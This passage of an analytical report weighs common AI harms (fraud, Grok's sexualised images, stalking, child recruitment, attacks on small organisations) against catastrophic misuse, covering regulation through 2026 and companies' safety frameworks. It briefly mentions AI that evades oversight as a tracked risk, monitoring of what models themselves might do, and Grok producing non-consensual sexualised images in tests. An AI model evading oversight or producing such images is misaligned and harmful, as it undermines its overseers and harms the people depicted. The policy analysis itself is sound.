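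Determined users could also make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website, which the January restrictions didn't cover. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said that the subjects hadn't consented. Specialist "nudifier" sites, which make clothed people look naked, remained popular too. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the ten leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026.

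Those visits show that demand continued after X's restrictions, but not how much of it moved from Grok. Some people visit repeatedly, others may leave without making anything, and there is no comparable figure for the months before the restrictions. It seems unlikely that all the demand moved, because many of the January users were joining in with something they saw on X, and a separate website has neither the posts that prompted them nor the audience.

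### What regulators had done by December 2026

Governments reacted quickly at first. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) mentions national bans, notably in Malaysia, some of which ended after xAI added safety measures. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but said the investigation would continue.

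Ofcom's investigation was still open in the autumn. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom hadn't yet decided whether it had grounds for a provisional finding against the company. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because British law didn't cover that kind of generation. The standalone app, which X's January restrictions had missed, was therefore outside this investigation too.

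The European Commission opened its own case against X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still undecided in December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has.

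On 2 December 2026 a new EU rule banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers tools designed for this purpose and general products without reasonable safety measures. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

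The ban may not cover everything that alarmed people in January. The provision on adults, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers images of a person's "intimate parts" or of "sexually explicit activities". A picture that puts a woman in a bikini might not qualify, although many Grok users asked for such pictures and the CCDH counted them as sexualised.

On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudifier sites were still online. The one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge a law, but this fits Shultz and colleagues' warning that much of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU. The threat of a large fine does little if the regulator can't collect it. Fontana and colleagues cite research in which a new American law also failed to reduce activity on three forums where people made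 these images.

British and American rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but that helps only after somebody has found and reported them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to put more responsibility on app stores, payment companies and the firms that host nudifier sites. These businesses are fewer and easier to reach than the sites' owners, and a nudifier that can't take payments or appear in an app store is harder to use even if it stays online. The Commission has taken a first step by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudifiers.

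## Weighing common harms against catastrophic misuse

Grok's pictures were an extreme case of low-sophistication harm, which people can cause with little skill or money and which usually does modest damage to each of many victims. But AI companies have made their most formal safety commitments about catastrophic misuse, meaning the use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example with biological weapons. The right balance between the two depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows, and on how much further work would help in each area.

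### Which harms have formal thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the companies' priorities. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Company | Dangers with thresholds | How bad the harm has to be |
|---|---|---|
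| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; AI that automates research | Catastrophic, such as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that evades oversight or automates AI research | Severe, with two lower levels for significant harm |

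None of the three frameworks has a threshold specifically for fraud, stalking, sexualised images or the recruitment of children. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social impacts, and Google leaves them to its wider responsibility practices. OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

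The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, seems to have a similar emphasis. In a separate document on how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, OpenAI (2026) lists the risks as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU deals with sexualised images through the ban that took effect on 2 December.

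Companies can still act against a harm that has no threshold. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year. But a usage policy mostly works after release, when a company catches someone breaking it. A threshold makes the company assess a model before release, and can delay that release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company temporarily slowed its work in August 2026, partly because a model called Astra might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had. OpenAI has no comparable rule that would make it slow down if a new model were unusually good at romance scams.

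OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Fraud meets some of these criteria. The route to harm is obvious, and researchers have already tested models on phishing and romance scams. Whether the harm is "net new" is less clear, because fraud long predates AI, but AI can now write a tailored phishing email for a few cents, when it used to take a person half an hour. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. An industry-backed group put worldwide fraud losses at $442 billion in 2025, so AI would have to be responsible for about 45 percent of them to reach even $200 billion. OpenAI's definition also leaves open whether millions of separate crimes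 can count as one severe harm, and if they can't, no common harm will qualify, however large the total.

OpenAI's lower cyber threshold partly covers attacks on small organisations, because it applies to models that could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. Google's lower levels are another possible template for common harms. One covers weapons attacks that would be significant but not severe, and Google says it may add such levels for other risks.

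### The case for more attention to common harms

Common harms are already happening, so nobody has to estimate their likelihood. Fraud victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and preventing 1 percent of that would have saved them about $209 million. Many victims in earlier cases, such as older people with savings and the children whom gangs recruit from care homes, already had little protection.

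Totals in dollars can hide how much harm poorer victims suffer. Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that each additional dollar matters less. On that assumption, a $1,000 loss hurts someone who has $5,000 about 110 times as much as someone who has $500,000:

ln(5,000 / 4,000) ÷ ln(500,000 / 499,000) ≈ 110

The exact ratio depends on the assumption, but the direction is hard to dispute. If AI makes it profitable to defraud people with little money, as Herley's theory predicts, the damage could grow much faster than reported losses.

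Progress against common harms is also easier to measure. Insurance claims showed within a year or two that Hyundai and Kia's software upgrade reduced thefts and that vandalism rose. A company or government that tries a measure that doesn't work against fraud or image abuse has a reasonable chance of finding out and trying something else.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related argument for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and they say resilience is the most neglected part today and must become central. They argue this partly because highly capable models will probably stay widely available, so society can't depend only on controlling them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal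 Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet, which societies made safer largely by changing the things around them.

Earlier cases offer some support for this. A check by a bank or a steering wheel lock can stop a crime whatever tools the offender used to prepare it.

Google's framework already depends partly on resilience. It recommends only moderately strict protection against the theft of models that reach its cyber threshold, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage. Its reasoning on manipulation is similar. If nobody builds those defences, the case for moderate protection is weaker.

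Resilience may no longer be the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on societal resilience. But a pledge isn't yet spending, and the total doesn't show how much would go to common harms, because resilience also includes preparing for catastrophes such as pandemics.

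### A million small losses or one disaster

The usual reply is that rare disasters can outweigh common harms even if they almost never happen. Suppose that fraudsters take $1,000 each from a million people every year, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. On average, the disaster costs

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

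Catastrophic misuse could plausibly cost a trillion dollars. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons concerns events comparable to Covid-19 or worse, and Covid cost the world many trillions.

The two harms are equal only because of the 0.1 percent, which is invented. The next table shows what happens if the true chance is ten times lower or higher:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Average loss per year | Compared with the fraud | Chance of 20 years without a disaster |
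|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | One tenth | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Equal | 98.0% |
| 1% | $10 billion | Ten times | 81.8% |

If the lowest and highest rows are equally likely to be right, their average is a better estimate than the middle row. The average of 0.01 percent and 1 percent is 0.505 percent, which makes the expected loss about $5 billion a year. Most of that comes from the possibility that the risk is high. So uncertainty about the probability is often a reason to take the disaster more seriously, unless there is good evidence against the higher figure.

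Such evidence accumulates slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, someone who started with those even odds should put them at about 55 to 45 in favour of the lower figure, and the expected loss would still be about $4.6 billion a year. In contrast, if a million people a year lose money independently of each other, chance would change the yearly number of victims by only about a thousand. A programme that prevented 2 percent of the losses would leave 20,000 fewer victims. Changes in how many people report fraud could hide that drop, but a survey might still detect it.

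A disaster also can't be undone. A bank can sometimes refund a fraud victim, and police who handle one case badly can do better in the next, but a society would learn from an engineered pandemic only after suffering it. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create a highly dangerous new biological agent could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. The example above counts only money, so it probably understates the disaster.

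A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that anyone can make a problem look as important as the fraud by imagining a large enough disaster. A $100 trillion disaster with a one in 100,000 chance each year also costs $1 billion a year on average, and it is very hard to show that the chance is actually one in a million. Expected harm is useful only if the probability reflects some evidence about how the disaster would happen, who would cause it and what currently stops them.

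OpenAI concluded that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That makes the ability required for a very damaging cyberattack much less speculative. OpenAI's finding doesn't show how many people want to carry out such an attack, and the study of hacking forums can't establish that because it didn't cover private groups.

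### Where another dollar would do most

The next dollar can be better spent on a danger with a smaller expected harm if a programme can remove a much larger share of that harm. If H is the average yearly harm and r is the share of it that a programme removes, the programme prevents rH of harm a year.

Suppose two programmes each cost $10 million a year. One prevents 2 percent of the million fraud losses and saves $20 million. The other cuts the chance of the disaster by 1 percent, for example from 0.1 percent to 0.099 percent. Its expected saving is $1 million if the chance starts at 0.01 percent, $10 million if it starts at 0.1 percent, and $100 million if it starts at 1 percent. The two programmes save the same amount if the chance starts at 0.2 percent. If 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely, the disaster programme saves about $50 million on average and is the better choice.

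That result depends on r as much as on the probability, and r is even harder to check for a disaster. Researchers can estimate how many stabbings a policing programme prevented, as the Home Office did for county lines, but nobody can count the biological attacks a safeguard prevented, at least when would-be attackers give up unnoticed. The best evidence is indirect, such as whether skilled testers can get past the safeguard.

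Safeguards against catastrophic misuse also have diminishing returns. The first effective filter on requests for help with biological weapons may matter enormously, while the fifth might add little. OpenAI says its high bar for severe harm lets it give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. That was a sensible reason to begin with catastrophes, but to decide when to spend the next million on something else, a company would need to know how much risk remains after its existing safeguards. In their frameworks, Anthropic and Google both promise to assess this remaining risk for the dangers with thresholds, but not for fraud or stalking.

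### Measures that help with both, and measures that compete

Some measures help against both common harms and catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include threat intelligence, rewards for people who report ways around its safeguards, and access controls for trusted users. Google's list includes account moderation and user verification. A team that investigates suspicious accounts can find extortionists as well as people who want to make weapons. A software patch protects both a dentist's office and a power company if they run the same program.

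The overlap is limited because a classifier trained to recognise requests about pathogens won't detect a romance scam, which even general commercial filters missed. Fraud safeguards therefore need their own training data and tests.

Verifying users' identities would probably deter scammers who rely on large numbers of fake accounts, along with some would-be attackers. But it would also create records that could leak. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has good reason not to give an identity document to another company. A service could reduce this problem by verifying only users who want its riskiest features.

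Other measures clearly compete for resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models in development uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the share varies a lot. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it expects staff to respond to the most urgent alerts within 30 minutes. This work mainly guards against what the models themselves might do, not misuse by customers, but engineers who are securing research computers have less time to work on detecting stalkers.

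Preventing common harms and preventing catastrophic misuse compete less for resources when different organisations do the work. A bank that hires fraud investigators takes nothing from a laboratory's biosecurity team, and a carmaker doesn't need AI researchers to fit immobilisers. Many of the best measures against common harms fall outside AI companies, so governments can do much of both kinds of work at once. The two compete mainly for regulators with technical skills, time in parliament and the attention of companies' senior staff.

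### Comparing five common harms

"Common harms" differ too much from one another for the category to guide spending. *AI-enabled future crime*, by Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) at University College London, was an early attempt to rank them. At their workshop, people from universities, the police, government and industry rated possible crimes by the harm to victims, the profit, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop.

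The participants ranked fake audio and video of real people among the most worrying crimes, along with tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail. Most examples of fakes involved deception, such as a video call that seems to come from a relative who needs money. The participants ranked AI-assisted stalking low because they thought it wouldn't work at scale, although they thought it could be extremely damaging to individuals.

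Expert ratings are opinions about the future, so they are useful mainly for the reasoning behind them. The concern about phishing holds up well. The reason for ranking stalking low is now much weaker, because an agent in the Hacker News experiment could investigate a pseudonymous account for $1 to $4. Cost is now less of an obstacle to stalking, though that doesn't mean stalking has become widespread.

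The next table compares five harms using the evidence from earlier sections. The entries on neglect and prevention are judgements because neither has a common measure.

| Harm | Scale | Severity for a victim | What AI adds | Neglect | Ease of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $20.9 billion reported to the FBI in 2025 | From trivial to the loss of life savings | Much cheaper conversation; share of losses unknown | Low for large losses, higher for small ones | Fairly good where banks can stop payments |
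| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million from Grok in nine days; number of victims unknown | Often serious; effect of fakes alone poorly measured | Very large, since AI makes the image | Falling, but enforcement is weak | Good on large platforms, poor on small sites |
| Stalking and harassment | No figures on AI-assisted cases | From distressing to fatal | Large in experiments; real use unknown | Probably high | Difficult once information is public |
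| Recruitment of minors for violence | 158 Swedish suspects under 15 in murder plots in 11 months of 2025; no comparable figures elsewhere | Extreme for those attacked and for the children | No documented case of an AI recruiter | Moderate, with police task forces at work | Moderate if adults intervene early |
| Attacks on small organisations | No reliable count of AI-assisted break-ins | From lost time to the loss of essential services | Saves labour; benefit to beginners disputed | Moderate, since cyber thresholds cover part of it | Good in principle, but many owners don't update software |

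Of these harms, fraud has the best-documented scale. Much of what would help doesn't involve AI companies, because banks, phone networks and platforms can interrupt a scam at several points. Fraud against people with little money is probably the neglected part, since their small losses barely add to the official totals.

AI companies have the clearest responsibility for sexualised images, because their tools can produce the images themselves. They also have the clearest opportunity to reduce this harm. X's restrictions probably helped to reduce the share of Grok's images that were sexualised, and they didn't require anyone to predict a rare event. Before releasing a model, a company could measure how often it will undress a real person in an image on request, much as it tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. A threshold based on that result would be much easier to apply than one based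 on the chance of a pandemic.

Recruitment of minors is at least as severe as any other harm in the table, but it is the weakest case for a measure aimed at AI. Human recruiters already find enough children, and in the Swedish study of children investigated for serious offences, social services had known of nearly nine in ten beforehand. More youth workers might do more good than a rule about chatbots. This could change if police find AI agents recruiting children, which is worth watching for.

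For small organisations, the best measures are old ones, such as automatic updates and secure default settings. AI agents make these measures more urgent. The measures also protect against some catastrophic attacks, so the aims of reducing common harms and preventing catastrophic misuse conflict least here.

The gap between what AI can do and what is known about its use is largest for stalking. Collecting better figures would be an inexpensive first step. The FBI already labels complaints that mention AI, and police who examine a stalker's phone could similarly record whether he used an agent to find his victim. These records would miss stalkers who are never caught. But if police found agent use on even a few percent of the phones they examined, companies would have good reason to test before release whether their models help stalkers find victims, as they already test for help with biological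 weapons.
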